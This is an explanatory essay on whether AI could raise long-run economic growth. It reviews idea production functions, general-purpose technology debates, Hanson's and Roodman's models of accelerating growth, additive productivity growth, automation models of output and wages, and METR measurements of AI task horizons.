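A succession of technologies does not guarantee steady growth either. In a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, several technologies coexist, but each adds less than the one before, and growth fades towards zero. Bekar and colleagues consider this contrary to the evidence. In these models, lasting growth depends on how much later inventions add, and neither gives a reason to expect each invention to add more than the last.

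### The idea production function

To explain where inventions come from, economists use an idea production function. It relates the flow of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas that already exist:

dA/dt = q × R^λ × A^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year. R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas, and q measures how productive research is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional research adds, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they mainly serve as better tools, and negative if they mainly leave harder ideas to find.

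Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = q × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

If φ = 1, A drops out of the equation. A constant amount of research then produces a constant growth rate, and more research produces a permanently higher one. Paul Romer's 1990 model has this form. It belongs to endogenous growth theory, in which choices within the economy, such as how much to spend on research, determine the long-run growth rate.

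If φ is below 1, constant research produces ever slower growth, because the stock of ideas keeps rising and each further percentage increase takes more effort. Jones built his semi-endogenous growth theory on this case in 1995. In his theory, ideas grow at a steady rate only if research effort also keeps growing:

g = λ × (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

Neither q nor the level of R appears in this formula. If a country doubles its research effort once, it gets more ideas, but in the long run the number of ideas grows no faster than before.

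The two theories have very different implications for AI, so it matters whether φ is 1. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, calls φ = 1 a knife-edge condition because it has to hold exactly. With constant research, growth slowly dies away if φ is 0.99 and becomes infinite within a finite time if φ is 1.01. Jones called the value of 1 "completely arbitrary" and found it inconsistent with data on research and productivity. Horii also cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

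Some economists chose the knife-edge assumption because it gave the result they wanted. Robert Lucas made an equivalent assumption about education in 1988, and wrote that it was attractive because it produced sustained growth. But Jones's theory is also demanding, because it requires research effort to keep growing by a steady percentage, which in the long run means that the population must too. Horii cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that every model of steady exponential growth needs at least one knife-edge assumption.

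Horii's solution is to drop the assumption that anything grows exponentially. In his model, a constant number of new goods appears each year, older goods become cheaper relative to newer ones, and people spend little on the oldest. Measured GDP can then grow by a steady percentage even with φ = 0 and a constant population, because statisticians compare each year's goods only with those of the year before and then link the yearly growth rates together. If Horii is right, past steady growth is not evidence that φ equals 1.

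Thomas Philippon's work on additive growth, in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year, makes the task for a new technology look harder. If productivity rises by one unit a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent at 50 units to 1 percent at 100. In Philippon's theory, as Horii describes it, occasional changes such as new general-purpose technologies must raise the yearly gain by ever larger amounts for growth to last. A technology that doubled the yearly gain at 100 units would only bring growth back to 2 percent.

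### What happens when research effort doubles

The theories of Romer and Jones are far apart, as a worked example shows. If λ = 1 and φ = −2, new ideas become harder to find quite quickly. By Jones's formula, research effort then has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep the stock of ideas growing at an initial rate of 1 percent a year.

If research effort (R) doubles overnight and then keeps growing by 3 percent a year, the growth rate of ideas immediately doubles to 2 percent. With these exponents, the growth rate is proportional to R / A³, so it falls again as the stock of ideas (A) grows. It is back at 1 percent when A³ is twice what it would have been on its old path. The stock of ideas is then about 26 percent larger, since the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. Half of that gain arrives within about 20 years.

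The table compares this with the case of φ = 1, where research effort doubles once and is otherwise constant. "Extra ideas" means the gain over what the stock of ideas would have been without the doubling.

| Years after the doubling | Growth of ideas, φ = −2 | Extra ideas, φ = −2 | Growth of ideas, φ = 1 | Extra ideas, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 2.0% | 11% |
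| 20 | 1.4% | 13% | 2.0% | 22% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 19% | 2.0% | 49% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% | 2.0% | 172% |

The difference is enormous after a century, but after ten years it is only 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. American growth has varied by more than that between periods since 1950. A long transition can therefore look like a new growth rate for decades, even to someone who knows exactly when the change began.

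The past growth rate of 2 percent a year may be part of a transition. Jones has shown that growth can stay constant for a long time while a rising share of people work in research and the workforce becomes better educated. The research share and the level of education both have upper limits, so his theory predicts that growth will eventually slow. In the example with φ = −2, the growth rate of ideas would halve in about 33 years if research effort stopped growing.

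A tool that made every researcher twice as productive would double q instead of R, with the same results. AI that worked as a research tool, like the microscope, would therefore raise growth permanently only if φ were 1 or if the tool kept raising research productivity by a steady percentage every year.

### Doubts about the concept

Some economic historians think that general-purpose technologies explain little about growth. Alexander Field points out that a single-purpose invention, such as the cotton gin, can have large effects, while one with many uses, such as the felt-tip pen, can have very small ones. He also doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to support general lessons, and he thinks theorists have got some of the history wrong. He considers the steam turbine the critical invention for commercial electricity, rather than the dynamo, which had been under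 development for decades.

Bekar and colleagues reply that a felt-tip pen has close substitutes, whereas nothing can replace electricity in most of its uses. They count the lack of substitutes as one of six characteristics of a general-purpose technology. They partly agree with Field about the dynamo, because they define the technology as the whole evolving body of knowledge about generating and distributing electricity, rather than any one device. They also defend grouping different technologies together, noting that economists study monopolies as a class although no two are alike.

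In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent data to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. If electricity had prompted inventions throughout the economy, patents in many fields should cite electrical patents. Moser and Nicholas found that electrical patents received fewer citations than others, from a narrower range of fields, and that the citations tapered off sooner. Chemical patents were more general.

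Patent citations are a poor measure of electricity's influence, however, and probably understate it. Someone who invents a washing machine has no reason to cite a patent on generating electricity. Many elements of the new factory layouts that unit drive made possible were never patented, and Moser and Nicholas lacked data on computers and communications. These gaps do not establish how much of economic growth electricity explains.

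Ristuccia and Solomou's 2014 objection is more directly about growth. They found only modest productivity gains from electricity, and concluded that the theory either describes technologies that do not exist or repeats truisms about big inventions. Bekar and colleagues answer that a productivity surge is inevitable only in the early models. In the later ones, a surge may or may not follow.

That answer saves the concept but makes it less useful for forecasting, because a theory that is compatible with a surge, a slowdown or no visible change cannot be used to predict what the next technology will do to growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau avoid this problem by including a lasting effect on the whole economy in their definition. Bekar and colleagues object that the definition then cannot be used to test whether such technologies have that effect.

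They give the laser as an example. It has all six of their characteristics and is used in shops, hospitals and observatories. But it fitted easily into the existing economy and never caused the large disruptions that came with most other general-purpose technologies.

### Conditions for a permanent rise

A single technology could still raise growth for good by changing how the economy accumulates capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain this with a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which people do some tasks and machines do the rest. When productivity rises, output rises, and firms invest part of the extra output in more machines, which raises output again. The more tasks machines can do, the stronger this effect becomes. Long-run growth in output per worker is:

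growth of total factor productivity / (1 − α)

Here α is the capital share, which in this model reflects the importance of the automated tasks. If productivity grows by 1.33 percent a year and α is one-third, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year. If automation permanently raises α to one-half, that growth rate rises to 2.67 percent and stays there, even though productivity grows no faster.

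Automation has been going on for two centuries, yet American growth and the capital share were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. If so, to change this pattern AI would have to keep automating tasks faster than new ones appear.

Research could also raise growth permanently. If φ equals 1, a single permanent increase in research effort is enough, but the evidence for that value is poor. If φ is below 1, research effort has to grow at a permanently faster rate. In the example with φ = −2, raising the growth of ideas from 1 to 2 percent a year would require research effort to grow by 6 percent a year instead of 3.

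The number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population for long, because that would require a rising share of people to go into research, and the share cannot exceed 100 percent. Machines that did research themselves would not face this limit, as long as the economy could keep building more of them.

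## The case that AI begins a new growth mode

For most of history, a richer economy fed more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy richer still. People who expect AI to begin a new growth mode argue that this loop sped up growth for thousands of years, that it broke when families began having fewer children, and that AI could restore it. They also point out that the world's growth rate has risen enormously before.

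### Hunting, farming and industry

The best-known version of the precedent comes from Hanson, whose three growth modes span two million years. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so Hanson started from a series by the economist Brad De Long. De Long had estimated output from population, reasoning that most people in the past lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates, which gave him 54 data points for world output.

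Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but the doubling time of world output has shortened over the long run. Hanson suggested that world output might combine several exponentials, each with its own doubling time. A fast-growing activity would start out too small to notice and affect the total only once it had become a large part of the economy.

Simply adding exponentials together fitted the data well, but it took four of them, and one had a doubling time of 58 years that was hard to match to any era. Hanson preferred a version with three, which combines an old mode x with a new mode y as follows:

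output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' output. If *a* is much larger, total output is close to that of the bigger mode, so the economy switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. If *a* is close to zero, the modes complement each other and the economy switches very gradually. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. He estimated it at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, where better farming had freed workers for industry and industrial technology had improved farming.

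| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth a year | Began to dominate | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC | about 480 |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BC | about 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% | 2020 | more than 590 |

Nobody has observed the world economy growing at the rate in the last row. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the gap by treating the shift to industry as still under way. His equation implied that growth would keep rising after 2000, but it did not. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world output took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

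Hanson then used past transitions to project how fast a fourth mode might grow. In his estimates, farming output doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 144 times as fast as farming output. Before the hunting economy, the largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy doubled roughly 150 times as fast as that. If the next mode were faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

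He also estimated when the next growth mode might begin. If industry dominated for as many of its own doublings as hunting or farming had, the next mode would begin in 2067 or 2075. But if each mode had to multiply output by a similar amount, it should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before he published.

Hanson's projected speed of growth also kept changing. In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, suggested a doubling time of one month to four years. By May 2000 he suggested about two weeks, and said that, given his assumptions, a dramatic change within a century was hard to avoid. In the December 2000 version, he wrote of "days, not years", but said the data only "weakly" suggested it. His blog, Overcoming Bias, gives about a month.

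These estimates vary so much because three growth modes provide only two transitions, too few to establish a pattern. The transitions do show that a long period of steady growth can end. Hanson's separate model of an economy with machine intelligence also gives a less extreme growth rate, with a doubling time of 18 months according to Overcoming Bias.

His account also suggests that the activity behind a new mode should already exist on a small scale, growing far faster than the economy around it. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. For the next mode, Hanson pointed to computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years. But most such activities slow down before they transform the economy, so the rapid growth of AI computing is at most a hint of a new mode.

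### The loop between people and ideas

Hanson's equation describes past accelerations but doesn't explain them. A common explanation draws on a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts, Kremer found that over the last million years, the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

His explanation begins with a better method, such as a new crop, that lets the same land feed more people. Population then grows until income is back near subsistence. A larger population includes more people who might have the next idea, and everyone can use that idea at once, however many they are. Ideas therefore arrive faster, and so does the next increase in population. In its simplest form:

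dP/dt = k × P²

Here P is population and k is a constant. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. An endless series of these doublings takes only 2,000 years in total, so population would reach infinity on a definite date. This is called hyperbolic growth. No population can become infinite, so the equation has to stop applying before then.

Davidson argues that until about 1880, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable inputs, meaning that higher output led to more of each. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines make roughly twice as much. If they also have better methods, they make more than twice as much, and the economy can then expand all its inputs faster.

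Then people in the leading economies began having fewer children as they grew richer, instead of more. Higher output still paid for machines and research, but these alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Growth settled at a rate at which the rising number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

On this account, 2 percent growth is the exception that needs explaining. Roodman reaches a similar view using a different method, a model in which output feeds back into every input, including population and technology. He found that growth in this model almost never stayed constant, but either died away or kept accelerating. Standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that some input, such as technology, grows at a steady rate for reasons outside the model.

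Roodman also doubts that population explains the steadiness of American growth. The country's population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Charles Jones's explanation is that education and the share of people doing research rose over that period. Neither can rise forever, so his explanation also makes 2 percent growth look temporary.

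AI could restore the loop by taking the place of the additional people, because higher output would pay for more AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same argument. They add that an AI workforce could grow very quickly, and that output would jump if machines took over many tasks in a short time.

The new loop could also run faster than the old one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses how long each cycle physically takes. A child needs about two decades to become a worker, while a company can install a computer within months. However, building chip factories and power stations takes years.

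Growth could accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find. In Roodman's main example, it still tends to accelerate unless φ, the exponent that describes how past discoveries affect new ones, is below −9. He infers from data by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that φ is about −3 when research effort is measured by spending. But in his example every other major input, including the labour force, also grows with output. AI would have to replace people almost completely to serve as that growing labour force, and essential tasks that only people could do might still hold growth back.

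### A single acceleration

Hanson describes long periods of steady growth separated by jumps to a faster rate. The loop between people and ideas suggests instead that growth speeds up continuously, as in Kremer's account, where the farming and industrial revolutions are parts of one trend.

Roodman tested the second account with a statistical model. At its centre is this relationship:

growth rate of world output = s × Y^B

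Here Y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, as in the simple version of Kremer's equation. Roodman also allowed for slow decay in what people had built up and for random events, such as an epidemic that might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve.

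Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. When he plotted the data on a suitable scale, even the Industrial Revolution looked like a small deviation from a straight line.

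When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output reached infinity was 2047. Growth passed 30 percent a year about seven years earlier. The version of his paper posted in May 2026 has the same projection, and its data still end in 2019.

Roodman suggests that the projection might point to a great increase in output, with AI as the most plausible cause, though he does not expect output to become infinite. The projection might also be a sign of instability. When he let production use up natural resources in one simulation, output shot upwards and then collapsed to zero.

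Cold Takes points out that Hanson's growth modes and continuous acceleration both imply a dramatic speed-up this century. They differ more about the past century of steady growth, which is normal if growth comes in separate modes but an anomaly if it accelerates continuously.

The dates depend heavily on the data, as Roodman's alternative estimates make clear.

| Data used | Median year of reaching infinity |
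|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's output figures since 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World output since 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

The 2022 date has already passed. The change from 2031 to 2047 is more revealing, because adding 19 years of data moved the projected date 16 years later. The model does much worse with output per person, which typically reached infinity before 6600 BC in simulations starting in 10,000 BC. Roodman had warned, though, that the model suited total output better.

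Its implications for recent growth can also be checked. If random events and decay are ignored, the growth rate at any time is:

1 / (B × years left until infinity)

With B at 0.55 and 28 years left, the model implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output grew by an average of about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. Roodman found the same problem in his own checks. Growth was higher than the model implied during the nineteenth century, but since 1960 it has fallen steadily further below the model's predictions.

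Earlier extrapolations of this kind have also failed. The historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining to predict that technological progress would approach infinity by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth is now around 1 percent a year and slowing. Hanson also tried a hyperbolic curve, and the best fit reached infinity in 2004.

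Davidson's theory can explain these failures, because growth should have stopped accelerating once higher output no longer led to more people. But if the loop broke in about 1880, the theory does not predict a curve that fits right up to 2019, so the curve is weaker evidence for the theory. The case for a new growth mode then depends on AI restoring the loop, since the old trend will not bring a new acceleration by itself.

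### The trouble with ancient data

Most estimates of ancient output are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. Roodman, for instance, used $400 a person for 10,000 BC and earlier. That is reasonable if nearly everyone lived near subsistence, but the resulting output figures provide almost no evidence beyond the population figures.

Those figures are poor. Roodman traced one of Hanson's earliest data points, a population of half a million around 750,000 BC, to a 1984 paper that appears to contain an arithmetical error. The density and land area in that paper imply about 9.65 million people. Another of Hanson's figures came from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people living today, and those ancestors may have been only a small part of the population at the time.

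De Long's income estimates also have problems. He took a relationship between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and applied it to prehistory, when people lived under very different conditions. The method implied that average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, but later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison show a slight fall. De Long also multiplied total growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for new and better goods, but made no such adjustment for earlier centuries. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to modern growth and exaggerates the jump in Hanson's data.

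In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel examined the case for continuous acceleration and found most of the premodern data extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The better-grounded data were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He concluded that a single transition to modern growth explained the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration did.

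One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Garfinkel's essay, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, argues that parts of it rule out only one speed of acceleration, with B equal to 1, and that readers could mistake this for evidence against acceleration in general. Those parts would not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The commenter also says that judging how well a theory fits such noisy data requires an explicit statistical model, which Garfinkel did not use.

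Roodman checked whether errors in the old data could have misled him. He raised all the output figures, then lowered them, changing ancient figures much more than modern ones. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This is reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but it is weak evidence about errors that differ from one date to the next. For example, if the population estimate for the year 1 were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up over the following centuries could disappear. Roodman cites an uncertainty of 75 percent for that year.

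The data since 1500 are better and clearly show that growth accelerated, but the acceleration could be either the latest part of a very long trend or a single transition that took several centuries. The data also fit a third possibility, in which growth peaked in the mid-twentieth century and has been slowing since, as ideas became harder to find.

Even a single transition, as in Garfinkel's account, would show that growth can rise enormously, but one example is a weak basis for predicting when it might happen again. Davidson makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on a particular theory of history. Growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons economists don't fully understand, and he thinks 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another rise.

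### Straight lines and three breaks

Additive growth, in which productivity rises by the same amount each year, poses a different challenge. In *Additive Growth* (2023), Philippon found that American total factor productivity had risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. The same yearly gain amounted to 2.5 percent growth at first but only about 1 percent after 60 years.

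He tested the two theories by using each to forecast productivity ten years ahead in 23 countries. Forecasts that made the usual assumption of percentage growth had average errors 30 to 60 percent larger than those that assumed straight-line growth. Productivity also rose in nearly straight lines in South Korea and Taiwan while their economies grew very fast. If productivity keeps rising in straight lines, neither 2 percent growth nor an acceleration would be the natural outcome.

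Over longer periods, however, Philippon found breaks where the yearly gain jumped. He used British data before 1930 and American data afterwards to represent the most productive economy of each period. The growth rates in the table follow from his figures.

| Period | Yearly gain (productivity in 1930 = 100) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
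| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Each break raised the growth rate, which then declined again. Philippon connects the breaks to general-purpose technologies and the industrial revolutions, although the 1650 break came before the first industrial revolution.

The older figures are rough. Philippon had no direct measure of productivity before 1890, so he estimated it from British income per person and assumed that hours of work had not changed. Hours probably rose as rural families took up spinning and weaving at home. The ninefold jump in 1930 is also exaggerated, because he switched from British estimates to American measurements at that point. Using only American data, Jones and colleagues found that the yearly gain grew roughly three and a half times, from about 2 percent of the 1890 level before the 1930s to about 7 percent by 1950.

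Jones and colleagues regard additive growth as a useful approximation and say that a line curving slightly upwards could also fit the data. Their evidence begins in 1890, after birth rates had started to fall in the leading economies. It therefore covers a period when people were the input that investment could not expand, and cannot show what would happen to growth if machines replaced people.

If growth is additive, the break around 1930 also counts against the view that AI is one more general-purpose technology. People who hold that view often say that no earlier technology changed the pace of growth, but Philippon links the break to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, and the larger yearly gain has lasted for about ninety years. Their claim is nearly true in percentage terms, since the growth rate of income per person rose by only about half a percentage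 point after 1929.

A similar break caused by AI would still fall far short of explosive growth. If it multiplied today's yearly gain by three and a half, productivity growth would rise from about 1 percent to about 3.5 percent a year. The growth rate would then decline again, halving after about 29 years, when productivity had doubled.

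## Is AI a tool that people use or a worker in its own right?

Growth models of general-purpose technologies assume that people find the uses for a technology, and the number of people is limited.

AI may not need people for all of this. A system that could study a company's operations, find a use for itself, write the software and do the work would supply the effort that is scarce in these models. Much of the theory would still apply, since AI would spread across industries and prompt inventions there, and customers and regulators would still take time to adjust. But the stall in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model would probably be shorter, because fewer people would have to leave production to develop applications.

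For questions about growth, a technology counts as a tool if it raises the output of the person using it, and as a worker if it adds output without taking up anyone else's time. By this definition, a spreadsheet is a tool however good it is, and a system that settles insurance claims from start to finish is a worker, even though a company owns it. Many AI systems fall in between, because they do part of a job alone and then need a person.

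### Why more tools bring smaller gains

The standard equation for an economy in which people operate the machines is:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, including AI tools, and L is human labour. If a is one-third, doubling capital raises output by only 26 percent, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles.

With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, growth stops. If firms invest 20 percent of output each year and 5 percent of capital wears out, capital stops growing once it reaches four times annual output, because all investment then goes into replacing old machines. Better AI tools would raise the level of technology, A. If A doubled once, output would eventually rise 2.8-fold as firms added the equipment that the better technology made worthwhile, and then growth would stop again.

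### What changes when machines are workers

Now let firms build machine workers, M, that can do anything people do:

Y = A × K^a × (L + M)^(1−a)

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses an equation of this kind to describe an economy in which AI and robots can do all human work.

Investors put their money wherever it earns most, so they build equipment and machine workers until an extra dollar earns the same return in both. Once machine workers far outnumber people, this keeps K and M in a fixed proportion. Doubling total capital then doubles both, and output doubles too:

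(2K)^a × (2M)^(1−a) = 2 × K^a × M^(1−a)

Diminishing returns have disappeared, because the workforce now grows along with the equipment. Output is proportional to total capital. If K now stands for equipment and machine workers together, the equation becomes Y = BK, where B is the output from each unit of capital. Firms add sBK to their capital each year, where s is the share of output they invest, and lose dK to wear. Capital and output both grow at:

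g = sB − d

The table uses the same 20 percent investment rate and 5 percent depreciation as before.

| B | Growth a year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | never |
| 0.4 | 3% | 23 years |
| 1 | 15% | 5 years |
| 2 | 35% | 2.3 years |

This growth continues indefinitely without new technology, so it is a growth effect. If technology also improved, B would rise and growth would accelerate.

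But full automation would not necessarily cause explosive growth. At this investment rate, a fully automated economy would grow at an ordinary 3 percent a year if B were 0.4. Growth would exceed 30 percent only if B were above 1.75.

### What could keep B low

$100 of equipment and machine workers produces $40 of output a year if B is 0.4 and $200 a year if B is 2, which pays back the $100 in six months.

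B depends heavily on the price of a machine worker, the cost of the chips, robots and power supply needed to do one person's job. When a is one-third, halving this price raises B by 59 percent. Korinek put the price of one of Nvidia's leading chips at around $60,000 in 2024 and was certain that the same computing power would become much cheaper within a few years. He thought robots able to do any physical job were probably more than five years away, and until they exist, people remain a fixed input in much of the economy.

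Land, energy and raw materials are also hard to expand. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which a fixed input, such as minerals, receives 10 percent of national income. Each addition to capital then produces a little less than the one before, and growth eventually stops unless there is new technology.

Growth could take a long time to stop, though. If the scarce input has a 10 percent share, a tenfold increase in capital lowers B by only about a fifth. If B started at 2, capital would have to grow about a thousandfold before its growth rate fell from 35 to 15 percent a year. This holds only if firms can fairly easily substitute other inputs for the scarce one. An input with no substitute could halt growth much sooner.

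### Hanson's tenfold speed-up

Robin Hanson worked out a model of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He wanted to reconcile the fact that machines had raised wages for two centuries with the expectation that a machine that can do a person's job should lower them.

He answered that a computer competes with people for the job it takes over but also makes every other job more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and wages rise with the economy. Once they are cheap enough to do most jobs, the competition outweighs the added value, and wages fall as fast as computer prices do. People could still become richer if they owned a steady share of the capital.

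Hanson assumed that computer prices would halve every two years, population would grow by 1.5 percent a year and other technology would improve by 1 percent a year. In his model, world output grew by 4.3 percent a year without machine intelligence and by 45 percent with it, doubling every 18 months. When he kept some jobs for people, so that human labour's share fell from 25 to 5 percent instead of to zero, output doubled every 27 months.

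Most of this speed-up comes from the falling price of computers. To be conservative, Hanson assumed that doubling every input would less than double output. Building more machines therefore could not sustain growth by itself, whereas it can when Y = BK. If computer prices halved every four years, his equation would give growth of about 25 percent a year. If they stopped falling, growth would return to about 4.3 percent, even with machine intelligence. His forecast therefore depends on machine workers getting cheaper about as fast as computer hardware did in the 1990s.

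### Four scenarios for output and wages

Korinek and Suh instead ask whether some human work will always be too hard for machines. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, available computing power grows steadily, so machines take over increasingly hard tasks. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually do everything, which is their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

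| Scenario | What machines take over | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | About 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Depends on the remaining tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

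Wages can collapse while people still have tasks that only they can do. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, labour stays scarce only if the economy has more than nine units of capital for each unit of labour. With less capital, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they are capable of, so some people return to those tasks and everyone's pay falls to the return on a machine. In the fourth scenario, investment eventually supplies enough machines and labour becomes scarce again. Wages can also rise under full automation if machines speed up invention.

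The 18 percent growth rate depends on a strong assumption about saving. In Korinek and Suh's baseline, B, the output per unit of capital, is 0.5 and a tenth of capital wears out each year, so growth of 18 percent requires investment of 56 percent of output. With investment of 20 percent, the economy would not grow, since 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0. Households in the model save so much because capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. Real households might respond less to that return, or the owners of AI companies might invest most of the proceeds, and the model provides no way to tell which is more likely.

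### Co-pilots and co-workers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares AI as a tool with AI as a worker in a single model. In the model, less knowledgeable people do ordinary work and pass the problems they cannot solve to experts. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only advise, as a "co-pilot", so a person has to begin every piece of work.

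In the model, output is higher when AI is autonomous than when a person has to start every task. Computing power is plentiful but people's time is scarce, so some computers sit idle in the second case.

Who gains most depends on whether AI is a co-pilot or works autonomously. The least knowledgeable workers do best with a co-pilot, which helps them solve hard problems without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable do best with autonomous AI, which handles routine work and leaves them to deal with the exceptions. Ide and Talamàs think this may explain why evidence on AI and inequality looks contradictory. Studies of AI assistants, such as those used in call centres, often find the largest gains among the least skilled workers. But employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after ChatGPT came out, though other economic changes could also explain that.

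In Ide and Talamàs's model, total labour income rises when autonomous AI arrives, whereas wages collapse in Hanson's model and in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. One reason for the difference is that Ide and Talamàs hold computing power fixed, so firms cannot keep building machine workers. For the same reason, their model compares two levels of output and has no implications for long-run growth.

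### How many machines one person can supervise

An AI system that sometimes needs help is partly a tool and partly a worker. If one person can supervise ten machine workers, the workforce can grow about tenfold, but then it is fixed again. Output eventually rises about tenfold, and growth returns to its old rate. That gain would be enormous, but a lasting increase in the growth rate would require the number of machines per supervisor to keep rising. If that number rose by 30 percent a year, output would eventually grow about that fast.

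This number depends on how long an AI can work before someone has to check it and how often the check finds a mistake. The table assumes that each of the AI's tasks would take a person an hour, that checking each one takes ten minutes, and that a person redoes any that failed.

| Tasks done correctly | Human hours per 100 tasks | Output per human hour, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67 | 1.5 times |
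| 80% | 37 | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 18 | 5.7 times |
| 100% | 17 | 6 times |

Even a perfect system raises output per hour only sixfold here, because people still have to check its work. If each task were eight hours long and still took ten minutes to check, the limit would be 48-fold. If checking time grew in proportion to task length, the limit would stay at sixfold.

### What AI systems could do alone in 2026

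METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks AI models can handle. It gives them software tasks, finds out how long each one takes a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

These horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 tasks of 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please) puts Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours in May.

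The latest figures are very imprecise. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and METR had too few harder ones to find where it fails. Lee notes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artefact.

Horizons are also much shorter when the test demands more reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that there are no figures for 95 or 99 percent, levels closer to what many employers would want before they stopped checking.

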